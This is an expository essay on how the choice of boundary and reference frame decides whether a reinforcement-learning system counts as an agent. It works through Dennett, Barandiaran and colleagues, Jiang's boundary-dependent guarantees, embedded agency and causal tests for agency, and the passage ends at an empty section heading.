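# How the choice of boundary and reference frame decides whether a reinforcement-learning system counts as an agent

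## Agents, environments and the question of what counts as an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward. Researchers call the program the "agent" and its surroundings the "environment". Engineers have built such programs to play backgammon, Go and Atari video games. Philosophers and biologists use "agent" in a more demanding sense, to mean something that can steer outcomes toward a goal. It is disputed whether a reinforcement-learning system is an agent in that sense. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argued that the question has no answer until the person asking it has made several choices, beginning with where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings.

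### A mouse looking for cheese

In a simple example, a mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, with cheese in the top right. At each time step, the program that controls the mouse receives an observation (the square the mouse is on) and picks an action (up, down, left or right). It then receives a reward of 10 if the move reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. A move into a wall leaves the mouse where it was. When the mouse reaches the cheese, the run ends and a new one begins.

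*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the standard definitions. A state is the information about the situation that the agent uses to make its choice. Strictly, it has to include everything about the past that affects the future. Here the mouse's square is enough. If the cheese moved whenever the mouse had visited a certain corner, the state would also have to record whether that visit had happened.

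A policy is the rule that maps each state to probabilities of actions, written π(a|s). What a policy earns over time is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a shortest route to the cheese takes four moves and has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, while a detour of six moves has a return of about 5.90. With γ = 1, both routes have a return of 10, so neither is better.

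The value function v_π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows policy π from there on. Under a policy that always takes a shortest route, a square next to the cheese has value 10, a square two moves away has value 9, and a square three moves away has value 8.1. Each value equals the expected reward of the next move plus γ times the expected value of the square that move leads to, a relation known as the Bellman equation. Under a policy that always moves left, every square has value 0.

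The grid as a whole is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of sets of states, actions and rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of the next state s′ and reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the program received only partial information about the state, such as the strength of the smell of cheese, the task would be a partially observable MDP.

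During training, the program changes its policy as rewards come in. One simple method keeps, for every square and every move, the average of the returns that followed, and comes to prefer the moves with the highest averages. During deployment, people often switch off the updating and run a frozen policy, which is a trained policy whose parameters no longer change. In this case, it is a fixed table that gives a move for each square. People call both the learning program and the frozen policy "the agent", but the two behave differently if someone moves the cheese to the bottom right corner. A program that is still learning, and still tries an unfamiliar move now and then, will find the cheese. The frozen policy will take the mouse to the empty top right corner on every run.

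This loose usage has roots in how the field thinks about learning. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) described a widespread assumption that learning is a search that ends when it finds a solution, as when a program plays backgammon until it plays well enough and then has no more to learn. They wanted researchers to also study systems that keep adapting.

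Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan's other complaint is that the MDP and its variants provide a standard mathematical model of an environment, but there is no clear standard model of an agent. They regard a popular learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, as one example of the logic that could underlie an agent. It does not describe agents in general the way an MDP describes decision problems in general. In the mouse example, the definitions specify the grid in full, while the agent is whatever supplies the moves.

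There has since been at least one serious attempt to fill the gap. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) defines a "canonical agent model" by sorting possible histories of observations and actions into classes. Two histories belong to the same class if they lead to the same predictions about the agent's future actions, whatever observations come next. These classes are the agent's states, and together with the probabilities of moving between them they form the smallest model of its kind that predicts everything predictable about the agent's behaviour. But the definition assumes that someone has already fixed the interface, which consists of a finite set of at least two actions and a finite set of at least two observations. A thermostat that registers "cold" or "warm" and switches a boiler on or off also has such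 an interface. The model therefore describes how a system behaves once someone has chosen to treat it as the agent, but doesn't settle whether it should count as one.

### The rock, the thermostat and the robot

Some philosophers think that reinforcement-learning systems deserve to be called agents. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* simply uses "agent" as the name for the learner and decision maker, whereas *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that these systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of a richer form of it. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends on the conditions, which are hard to pin down. A rock rolls down a hill and comes to rest at the bottom, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and a robot collects empty cans in an office and returns to its charger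 before its battery runs out. Most people would call the robot an agent sooner than the rock and would hesitate over the thermostat, but it is much less obvious what principle they are applying.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the usual source for this puzzle, approached it through prediction. He introduced the idea of an intentional system in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and in *True Believers* (1981) he set out three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one predicts behaviour from the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a later summary of the essay, gives a rock sliding down a slope as a case where this works well. From the design stance, one ignores the makeup and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether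 it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

For Dennett, a system is a believer in the full sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He raised the objection that a lectern would then qualify, since we could predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. He answered that the strategy gives us no prediction about the lectern that we did not already have. For a chess computer, it lets us narrow the many legal moves in a typical position to perhaps half a dozen likely ones, without knowing anything about the circuitry.

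Dennett held that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. An engineer who understands a thermostat has no need to ascribe beliefs to it, which may seem to make agency depend on the observer's limitations. Dennett answered this with a story about Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. Watching a stockbroker order 500 shares, they foresee the exact motions of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But unless they also see him as having beliefs and desires, they miss that countless other motions would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

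On this view, the thermostat counts as a believer, but only a very rudimentary one. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other inputs and outputs, so little about its internal states ties them to heat. As it gains several ways of sensing temperature, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, there are fewer other jobs it could do without internal changes. On this view, there is no point in that progression at which a mere device becomes a real believer.

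### From three conditions to four

Researchers in a different tradition define agency by how the system is organised. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives three conditions for agency that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

The first condition is individuality, which means that the system must define its own boundary with its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer as "the workplace", but nothing in those objects makes them a unit. If every agent needed an observer to define its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on. A living cell doesn't need an observer to do this because it produces its own membrane.

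The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be the active source of what passes between it and its environment. Someone diving into the sea and someone falling off a cliff are in nearly the same physical situation during the fall, but the diver brought the fall about by a sequence of muscle movements. The system must adjust the conditions of its exchange with the environment at least some of the time, but it need not supply all the energy, so a gliding bird qualifies.

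Normativity, the last of the three, means that the system acts according to goals or norms that arise from its own organisation. It can fail to meet them, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

Barandiaran and colleagues tested the conditions on borderline cases. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate within a genuine individual, but they are not governed by any norm of that person's, so they are not actions. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what its organism requires, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims toward food, with its metabolism regulating the swimming, meets all the conditions. Robots meet them less well. People usually call robots agents only because their parts hold together mechanically and a designer finds their performance useful. The definition does not restrict agency to living things, but anything else would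 need an organisation that sustains itself in a comparable way. The full definition also requires the system to adjust "adaptively", meaning that its adjustments must help to maintain some of the processes that constitute it.

These conditions are hard to express mathematically. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) recounts that McGregor raised this objection in 2016 and proposed describing agents from the outside, using the intentional stance. It adds that much of the formal work since then has done the same.

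Abel and colleagues took the 2009 definition as their starting point and rearranged it into four parts. To have agency, a system must

1. have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings;
2. be the source of its own actions;
3. have a goal or norm that regulates its dealings with the environment;
4. adapt, in the sense that it steers what happens to it in the light of that goal, choosing its outputs on the basis of its inputs.

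For Abel and colleagues, a system that lacks any one of these conditions has no agency, although they leave room for an account in degrees. They rearranged the conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 paper, making adaptation a separate condition instead of tying it to self-maintenance. They also let an observer establish the boundary, whereas the 2009 paper required the system to establish it for itself. Abel and colleagues did not think the exact wording mattered much, and expected their conclusion to hold under whatever definition of agency people finally settle on.

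### The reference frame and the argument

Applying the four conditions to an actual system first requires four choices, which Abel and colleagues together call a reference frame. The mouse program illustrates each choice.

| Condition | Choice that the frame must contain | In the case of the mouse program |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What is inside the agent and what is outside | Does the stored table of averages belong to the agent, or only the rule that reads it? |
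| Source of action | A reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding what causes the actions | Does the causal description contain only squares and moves, or also the process that produced the table? |
| Goal | A principle for telling meaningful pursuit of a goal from the trivial kind | Is it enough that the mouse ends up at the cheese, or must "it seeks cheese" predict more than a plain list of its moves? |
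| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count as meaningful | Does moving differently on different squares count, or only a change in the table? |

They allow each component to be defined precisely in more than one way. For instance, a boundary could be a cut in a graph or a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that statistically screens off the inside of a system from the outside.

With this in place, the argument runs as follows. Premises 2, 3 and 5 adapt results by earlier writers.

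1. A system has agency if, given a choice of boundary, it is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts; if any of these is missing, it does not.
2. Nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries between themselves and their environment, and key quantities of an agent can change with the boundary chosen.
3. There exist cases with at least two plausible choices of causal variables, such that one choice identifies an agent in the causal model and the other rules it out.
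4. For nearly all input-output systems, whether the system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point, and the choice of that reference point is arbitrary.
5. For many input-output systems there are at least two reference frames, and in most cases many more, such that the system is adaptive according to one and not according to another.
6. Therefore agency itself is frame-dependent: every measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame.

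Abel and colleagues argue that the boundary and the other three conditions for agency all depend on the reference frame, so their case does not rest on the boundary alone. They anticipated that readers might think it depends mostly on the boundary, where moving the line arguably just picks out a different system.

They describe their definitions, claims and arguments as purely philosophical. The paper doesn't give a rigorous mathematical definition of a reference frame or formally prove its conclusion. They suspect that the building blocks for both already exist in the field, and leave both to later work. They also don't say how to choose a frame, beyond suggesting that Dennett's test of usefulness might become a rule for preferring the frames that predict or explain best.

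## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot and use the word "agent" for only one part of it, the learning program that decides how to use the battery. This program receives a signal that the battery's charge is "high" or "low" and picks "search", "wait" or "recharge". The robot also has sensors for detecting cans, an arm and gripper for picking them up, and software for steering around the office. The arm, the steering software and the battery are all part of the agent's environment, even though they belong to the same machine.

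An observer could just as well draw the boundary around the whole machine, which takes in light and acts by pushing on the floor and the cans. Or the observer could draw it around all of the software but not the motors and sensors, so that the agent receives sensor readings and sends out voltages.

A program that plays Atari games offers even more places to draw the boundary. In the usual setup, an emulator (software that imitates the old console) stores the state of the game and draws the screen. Another program shrinks the image, and a neural network uses the smaller image to estimate how good each joystick move would be.

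| Where the line falls | What the agent receives | What belongs to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| At the emulator's memory | Everything in memory, including the state of the random-number generator | The rules that turn one state of memory into the next |
| At the screen | The full-size image | The whole emulator |
| After the shrinking step | The small image | The emulator and the shrinking program |
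| Partway through the network | Numbers computed by the earlier layers | The emulator, the shrinking program and the earlier layers |

These boundaries all divide the same computer as it plays the same game. Later sections discuss whether to count the training process as part of the system and, for a language model, whether to count its scaffold.

### The limit of control

Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. Software controlling a robot arm can send any voltage to a motor, but it can't put the arm in any position at will, because the arm has weight and may jam. So the motors and the arm are outside the agent. By the same rule, a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs belong to the environment.

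The boundary between agent and environment depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it, and the cube is still part of their environment. One robot can also contain several agents. If one program picks a destination and another controls the wheels, the destination is part of the environment's state for the second program.

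The rule is somewhat circular as a way of finding the boundary, because applying it requires already knowing what the agent is. It works better as a check on a proposed boundary. The battery program can freely choose among its three options and the full software can freely choose its voltages, so both pass. Sutton and Barto seem comfortable with this. They write that the boundary can go in different places for different purposes, and that in practice choosing the states, actions and rewards settles it. In one exercise, they ask where to draw the line between a driver and the environment. The actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning force on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to drive. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether it is a free choice, but give no answer.

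They are much firmer about the reward. The computation that produces it always counts as external to the agent, even if it takes place inside the robot's or animal's body. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. If the battery program controlled the code that counts cans, the program could get a perfect score by writing a large number into the counter.

Where the boundary is drawn matters for the stricter definitions of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent's goals to arise from its own organisation. An animal's body produces its own reward signals, so a boundary around the whole animal includes their source. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary more narrowly and leave that source in the environment, so the learner receives its goal from outside. A robot has trouble meeting the requirement under either boundary, because a designer wrote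 the code that computes its reward.

### Sticks, notebooks and other players

Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of what the person acts and observes with when they are tapping their way along a dark corridor, but when they are checking whether the stick is straight, it is the thing they are observing. Abel and colleagues credit Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What is an agent?* with the point that one might plausibly draw the boundary around the person with or without the stick.

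Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) go further in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, tracing the clean boundary to the Markov assumption. If the present state contains everything that matters for the future, the agent only has to navigate a world whose states are already defined. If it doesn't, some actions help build the state that later decisions depend on. For example, people tidy a desk before working at it, and expert Tetris players rotate a falling piece on the screen when they could have rotated it in their heads.

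People who extend the agent's boundary beyond the body rely mainly on an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers the address of a museum. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that his mind extends into it. A reinforcement-learning system could likewise learn to store the address in its network or to write it down, with the same result. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that depending on a thing doesn't make it a part of you, and that the notebook holds only "dead symbols".

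Reinforcement learning has a standard way to separate Otto from his notebook. The complete history of observations always satisfies the Markov assumption, so one can treat the notebook as part of a world that Otto observes only partially. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that this works formally, but object that it treats the agent as detached from a world it is helping to shape. Their objection is a reason to find the usual boundary unhelpful for some purposes, but it doesn't show that the boundary can't be drawn.

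Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can also change as the agent's control and understanding of its environment grow. For example, a robot that is learning to walk has to treat the position of its legs as something to observe and correct. Once it walks reliably, "go to the door" can serve as a single action. Sutton and Barto's rule allows the boundary to widen as the agent gains control, but not as it gains understanding, because the rule excludes knowledge.

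Other learners raise a related problem. Suppose the mouse needs a partner to open a door on its route, and the partner opens it half of the time. From the mouse's side, the partner is just a door that opens with probability 0.5. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, states this in general form. If the other players follow fixed policies during an episode, an observer can fold them into the environment by averaging over their actions:

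P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) · π(b | s)

Here a is the mouse's action, b is the partner's, and π is the partner's policy. The same averaging gives the new rewards. The result is an ordinary MDP in which every policy of the mouse has the same expected return as before. But if the partner learns between episodes to open the door nine times in ten, the mouse is in a different MDP, although the rules of the two-player game have not changed. It seems more accurate to say that the environment beyond the boundary has changed than to say, as Malenfant does, that the boundary itself has moved.

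### One learner, two guarantees

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, showed that moving the boundary can change standard theoretical results about how well a reinforcement-learning program will perform, even when the machine behaves in the same way and nothing else changes.

Jiang's smallest example is a contextual bandit, a one-step task in which the program receives a context, acts and collects a reward. The two contexts, A and B, are equally likely, and only one action is available. The reward is 1 in context A and 0 in context B. The program learns by choosing, from a set of candidate functions, the one whose reward predictions have the smallest average squared error. Here the set contains a single function, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts.

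Now suppose that a preprocessing step erases the difference between A and B. If the agent's boundary is drawn before this step, the environment has two contexts with fixed rewards. If it is drawn after the step, the environment has one context, whose reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The choice doesn't affect the learning program, which does the same computation on the same numbers and whose only candidate function gives the same output either way.

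The standard guarantee says that the program's expected reward is at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

where v* is the best achievable expected reward, C measures how thoroughly the data cover the available actions, and ε is the error from having limited data or fitting it imperfectly. The remaining term, ε_approx, is the average squared gap between the true expected rewards and the best candidate function. With one action, C is 1. Jiang sets ε to 0, and v* is 0.5 under both descriptions.

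If we draw the boundary after the preprocessing step, the true expected reward in the only context is 0.5. The candidate function is right, so ε_approx is 0 and the program has a guarantee of 0.5. If we draw the boundary before the step, the true rewards are 1 and 0, so the function is off by 0.5 in each context and ε_approx is 0.25. The guarantee drops to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is worthless because no reward in the task is below 0. The program earns 0.5 on average in both cases.

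The original form of the guarantee has a stricter requirement, called realizability, that the true value function must be among the candidates. The example meets this requirement under only one of the two boundaries.

Jiang also showed how to avoid the problem. The classical theory requires the function to be right in every state, and what counts as a state depends on the boundary. Jiang's replacement mainly requires the function's predictions to match the rewards on average, over the situations that the program's candidate policies would lead to. It also needs a condition on the squared error, so that fitting the data picks out the right function. The constant prediction of 0.5 meets these requirements wherever the boundary is drawn, and the guarantee is 0.5 in both cases. Jiang extended the analysis to Fitted Q-Iteration, an algorithm for tasks with many steps and a forerunner of the best-known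 Atari learners. But Jiang doesn't ask researchers to give up the older style of analysis, because its stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

### When the best policy changes

The bandit has only one action, so no policy is better than another. A slightly larger game, with the same structure as an example in Jiang's Appendix E, shows how the optimal policy can change too. The player goes through a left or a right door, and a lamp behind it lights up red or green. The lamp is red with probability 0.9 behind the left door and 0.5 behind the right door. The player presses a red or a green button and earns 1 point if the button matches the lamp. A preprocessing step turns the screen grey, so the network receives the same image for both colours.

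| | Line before the greyscale step | Line after it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Either door, then the matching button | Left door, then the red button |
| Best achievable return | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value of pressing red behind the left door | 1 if the lamp is red, 0 if it is green | 0.9 |
| Return of the fixed policy "left door, then red" | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The policy "left door, then red" wins nine games in ten under both boundaries, but it is optimal under only one of them. The optimal policy, the optimal values and the best achievable return are therefore boundary-dependent, meaning they change when the boundary moves even though the physical system stays the same. The expected return of a fixed policy from the start of the game doesn't depend on the boundary. Anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the scores, without deciding where the agent begins. The behaviour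 of a learning algorithm like Jiang's doesn't depend on the boundary either, once the set of functions it chooses from is fixed.

Jiang also lists the value functions of fixed policies and the Bellman error among the quantities that depend on the boundary (section 6.1). The Bellman error measures how far a function is from satisfying the Bellman equation. In the two-context bandit, the constant prediction of 0.5 has a Bellman error of 0 under the coarse description and 0.5 under the fine one. Sutton and Barto had constructed examples in which no amount of ordinary data reveals a function's Bellman error. Jiang regards that result as obvious, since changing the boundary changes the error but not the data.

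Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 and section 6.1 for the claim that such quantities depend on the boundary. In the preprint, however, Proposition 10 is about whether anyone can check realizability from data. Jiang imagines one world where every reward is a coin flip and another where a hidden table fixes the reward in each context as 1 or 0. If there are so many contexts that none is likely to come up twice, the data from the two worlds look alike, and no algorithm can do much better than guess which world produced them. Someone who can return to the same context several times can usually tell, because the reward will probably vary in the first world and will stay the same in the second. The proposition is still relevant to the boundary, since it means that ordinary data may not reveal whether a finer description would make apparent randomness predictable.

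### Learning from an expert that has more information

This matters in practice for imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert. Suppose the expert in the door game receives the screen in colour and the learner receives it in grey. The expert wins every game by matching the button to the lamp, so it has no reason to prefer the left door. If it always takes the right door, a learner that copies it will win only half its games, though it could win 90% by going left and pressing red.

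Giving more weight to demonstrations that earned more, a common remedy, doesn't help here because every demonstration earned 1 point. Giving the learner a record of earlier observations doesn't help either, because the colour appears in none of them. In Jiang's informal summary, demonstrations by an optimal expert "can be completely useless" to a learner with a coarser boundary.

Something similar could happen with Atari programs. Some researchers have trained networks to imitate a planner that tries out sequences of moves from the current position. The easiest way to do this is to copy the emulator's memory, which includes the state of its random-number generator. Every trial then unfolds exactly as the real game would, so the planner can prepare for "random" events that the network cannot predict from the screen. The planner could instead try to recreate the position by replaying the earlier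 moves and observations. This also resets the game to a state, but a different boundary defines that state.

Jiang calls the line at the emulator's memory "boundary 0", and every reinforcement-learning problem has something like it. In backgammon, for example, someone could roll all the dice before the match and seal the results in an envelope. If the state includes the contents of the envelope, nothing random happens after the first move. Worlds without chance allow simpler and more reliable learning algorithms, but using them here would mean trying to learn the values for a player who has read the envelope. A real player hasn't read it and may have no candidate function that comes close to those values.

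### The "different system" objection

These results show that whether a policy is optimal can depend on the boundary, but they don't yet show that whether a system is an agent can too. Whether the greyscale step is counted as part of the agent or the environment, there is still a program that takes in images, presses buttons and learns from its score. Moving the boundary in Jiang's examples doesn't obviously make the system fail any of the four conditions for agency. Abel and colleagues' premise about boundaries doesn't imply that agency depends on the boundary either.

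The boundary has to move further before agency itself changes. The whole can-collecting robot seems to start its own movements, while the arm alone moves when voltages arrive. A natural objection is that the robot and its arm are different things, so one may be an agent while the other is not. A person holding a stick weighs more than they do without it, and nobody concludes from this that weight depends on the observer's frame.

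Abel and colleagues reply that the other three conditions also depend on the frame. This doesn't really answer the objection, because it makes the argument rely on those conditions instead. If moving the boundary only changes which system is being discussed, then the premise about boundaries adds little support for the conclusion that agency is relative.

The premise still has some force against anyone who asks whether "the robot" is an agent without saying what the word covers. The whole machine, its software and its battery program are all reasonable candidates, and they may get different answers. The two sides disagree about what happens after the questioner has picked one. The objector expects a plain yes or no about the battery program, while Abel and colleagues expect to need three more choices before they can answer.

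An older solution is Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent define its own boundary. The observer would then have no boundary to choose, but most reinforcement-learning systems would fail the requirement, because a programmer decides where their inputs and outputs are.

### An agent computed inside its own environment

Everything so far assumes that the agent is cleanly separated from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action make the same assumption. But a real robot is made of the same matter as the office it works in, and the office can damage it.

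*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of an agent that is part of its world. The paper starts with an environment that can simulate any algorithm and that changes by one local rule applied everywhere. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour two steps ahead requires the present colours of the cell and the 24 around it.

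An agent in such a world is a pattern of cells that works as a small machine. Some cells hold its input, some hold its output, and others hold its internal state. The grid's rule alone computes the output and updates the internal state, and one step of the machine may take many steps of the grid. In reinforcement-learning terms, the input is an observation, the output is an action, and the internal state is the set of parameters. The function that produces the output is the policy, and the one that updates the internal state is the learning rule.

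Lewandowski and colleagues then prove when this pattern has a proper agent-environment boundary. For some number of grid steps, the outside cells that influence the internal state must be exactly the input cells. If so, the machine is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable MDP, and the standard picture of an agent facing an environment is correct. The condition fails if a stray pattern can overwrite the machine's memory without passing through the input cells. By that standard, the can-collecting robot would lose its clean boundary if someone opened it and swapped a memory chip.

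Once someone has chosen which cells make up the machine, the grid's rules, not the observer, determine whether the condition holds. But the condition doesn't determine which cells to pick. Under a uniform local rule, the next state of any finite patch is determined by the patch and a zone of cells around it. For a three-by-three patch, that zone is a ring of 16 cells, whether the patch is running a program or is blank. So an exact boundary of this kind doesn't distinguish agents from anything else. Markov blankets, which a later section discusses, are another attempt to find boundaries by a rule.

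An agent inside the world is always smaller than its environment, which the usual picture leaves out. Ten black-or-white cells have 1,024 possible patterns. If its input never changes, a machine with ten cells of internal memory must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps, so it cannot produce some longer sequences of behaviour. Adding cells raises this limit but never removes it, whereas the grid is infinite.

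Lewandowski and colleagues argue that such an agent does best to keep adapting, and propose a measure of its ability to do so, called interactivity. Interactivity is the difference in length between the shortest computer program that can write out the agent's future inputs and outputs from scratch and the shortest that can do so given the record of past ones. An agent that repeats one move forever scores close to zero, because a short program can write out its future even without the record. One that behaves at random also scores close to zero, because the record doesn't help shorten the program. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but follows from what came before. The researchers say their idea that interactivity captures adaptive ability is speculative.

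Interactivity also depends on where the boundary is drawn, because the calculation uses only what crosses it. In the team's experiments, almost nothing lies outside the boundary. The agent's only input is its previous action, and it has to produce sequences of actions that it can predict only by continuing to learn. Deep networks with the usual nonlinear units failed to keep doing this, while deep networks without them succeeded and did better as they grew larger. By this measure, a system can be highly adaptive even without an outside world.

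## Which variables describe the system, and whether it causes its own actions

Abel and colleagues require an agent to be the source of its own actions. They contrast a bird flapping its wings, which seems to be the source of its own movement, with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, where the push comes from the ball and its operator. To apply the condition, they use a causal test from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

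A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes this test, because it would charge a different price if it knew its customers had begun to care more about price. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the underlying idea that an agent acts because it expects a result that it wants.

Passing the test requires more than being the source of an action. A Parkinson's tremor starts inside the person but fails the test, because it would be the same whatever its effects were. The test therefore also covers much of what Abel and colleagues list separately as having a goal and adapting. They say only that it "roughly" captures the source of action.

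### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can make the security company call. Arrows run from the burglar and the earthquake to the alarm, and from the alarm to the call.

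An intervention sets one variable from outside and lets the others respond. If someone sets off the alarm by hand, the company may call, but no burglar appears. Records alone would show that calls and burglaries tend to go together. The intervention shows that the alarm causes the call but not the burglary.

An influence diagram is a causal graph that marks some variables as decisions and some as utilities, which are numbers the decision maker tries to maximize. The remaining variables are chance variables. Everitt and colleagues compare a plain causal graph to Dennett's physical stance and an influence diagram to his intentional stance. Modellers often declare which variables are decisions, but Kenton and colleagues wanted to determine the labels by experiment.

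Ordinary interventions aren't enough for this, because their timing matters. A mouse can adjust to someone moving its cheese only if it finds out before settling on a policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents this difference by giving every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. Interventions on mechanism variables happen before the policy is chosen, and interventions on ordinary variables happen after. Kenton and colleagues use a variant of this mechanised causal model.

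### The mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each affects the next. Their mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness p and the cheese probability q.

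If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese by landing on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so right is the better choice. When q drops to 0.1, the two chances swap and left becomes better. Left is also better when p = 0.25 and q = 0.9, because the ice usually makes the mouse slide opposite to its choice, so it should choose left to reach the right. If either p or q is 0.5, both choices give it an even chance.

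While q is 0.9, a clockwork mouse that always goes right does just as well as a real one. After q drops to 0.1, the clockwork mouse gets the cheese 30 percent of the time, while a real mouse that has learned about the change goes left and still gets it 70 percent of the time. Their choices before the change don't distinguish them, which is one reason Kenton and colleagues object to measures of agency that use only a system's actual behaviour.

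The cheese comes after the mouse's choice, but q can still cause the mouse's policy. Kenton and colleagues explain this with a bandit, here a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on the arm it picked in the first and the reward it received, which depended on how the arms pay out. If the modeller leaves the first round's events out of the graph, an arrow remains from the payout mechanism to the policy. The modeller then merges the two rounds' copies of each mechanism into one.

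The mouse's case works the same way if it plays many times and learns from earlier rounds. An intervention on an ordinary variable changes a single round after the learning is over. An intervention on a mechanism lasts through all the rounds, so the mouse has time to adjust, and the arrow that seems to run backwards in time summarizes this learning.

### Finding decisions by experiment

The procedure starts from a list of variables and their mechanisms. For each ordered pair, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes the first variable and draws an arrow to the second if it responds. The mouse model has six variables and therefore 30 ordered pairs. The experimenter may have to test each pair under every combination of settings of the other four variables, so the work grows quickly with the number of variables.

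The arrows that reveal agents are certain arrows between mechanisms, called terminal edges. Take two ordinary variables, W and V, and suppose that V's mechanism responds to W's mechanism. The arrow between the mechanisms is terminal if

- it remains when the variables that W affects stop responding to W; and
- it disappears when the variables that V affects stop responding to V.

If the arrow remains in the first case, W matters for its own sake and not just for its effects. If it disappears in the second, V's mechanism was responding because of V's effects. A road also responds to a change in traffic by cracking in a new pattern, but it would crack the same way even if the cracks had no effect on anything.

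The mouse's policy responds to q. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the arrow from q passes the first check. For the second check, suppose the experimenter places the mouse left or right at random, regardless of its choice. The choice then affects nothing, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy when q changes. The arrow disappears, so it passes the second check too and is terminal.

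The policy also responds to p, but only because the mouse's position affects its chance of getting cheese. If the experimenter hands out cheese with a fixed probability wherever the mouse lands, slipping no longer affects that chance, and the policy stops responding to p. The arrow representing this response is therefore not terminal.

A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge starts from its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the position a chance variable.

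For the rock, the variables could be its size, the width of the pipe and the flow of water. Widening the pipe changes the flow but not the rock's size. No terminal edge runs into the mechanism for the rock's size, so there is no decision and no agent. Whether a thermostat or a frozen policy counts as an agent depends on whether the model includes the process that produced it.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

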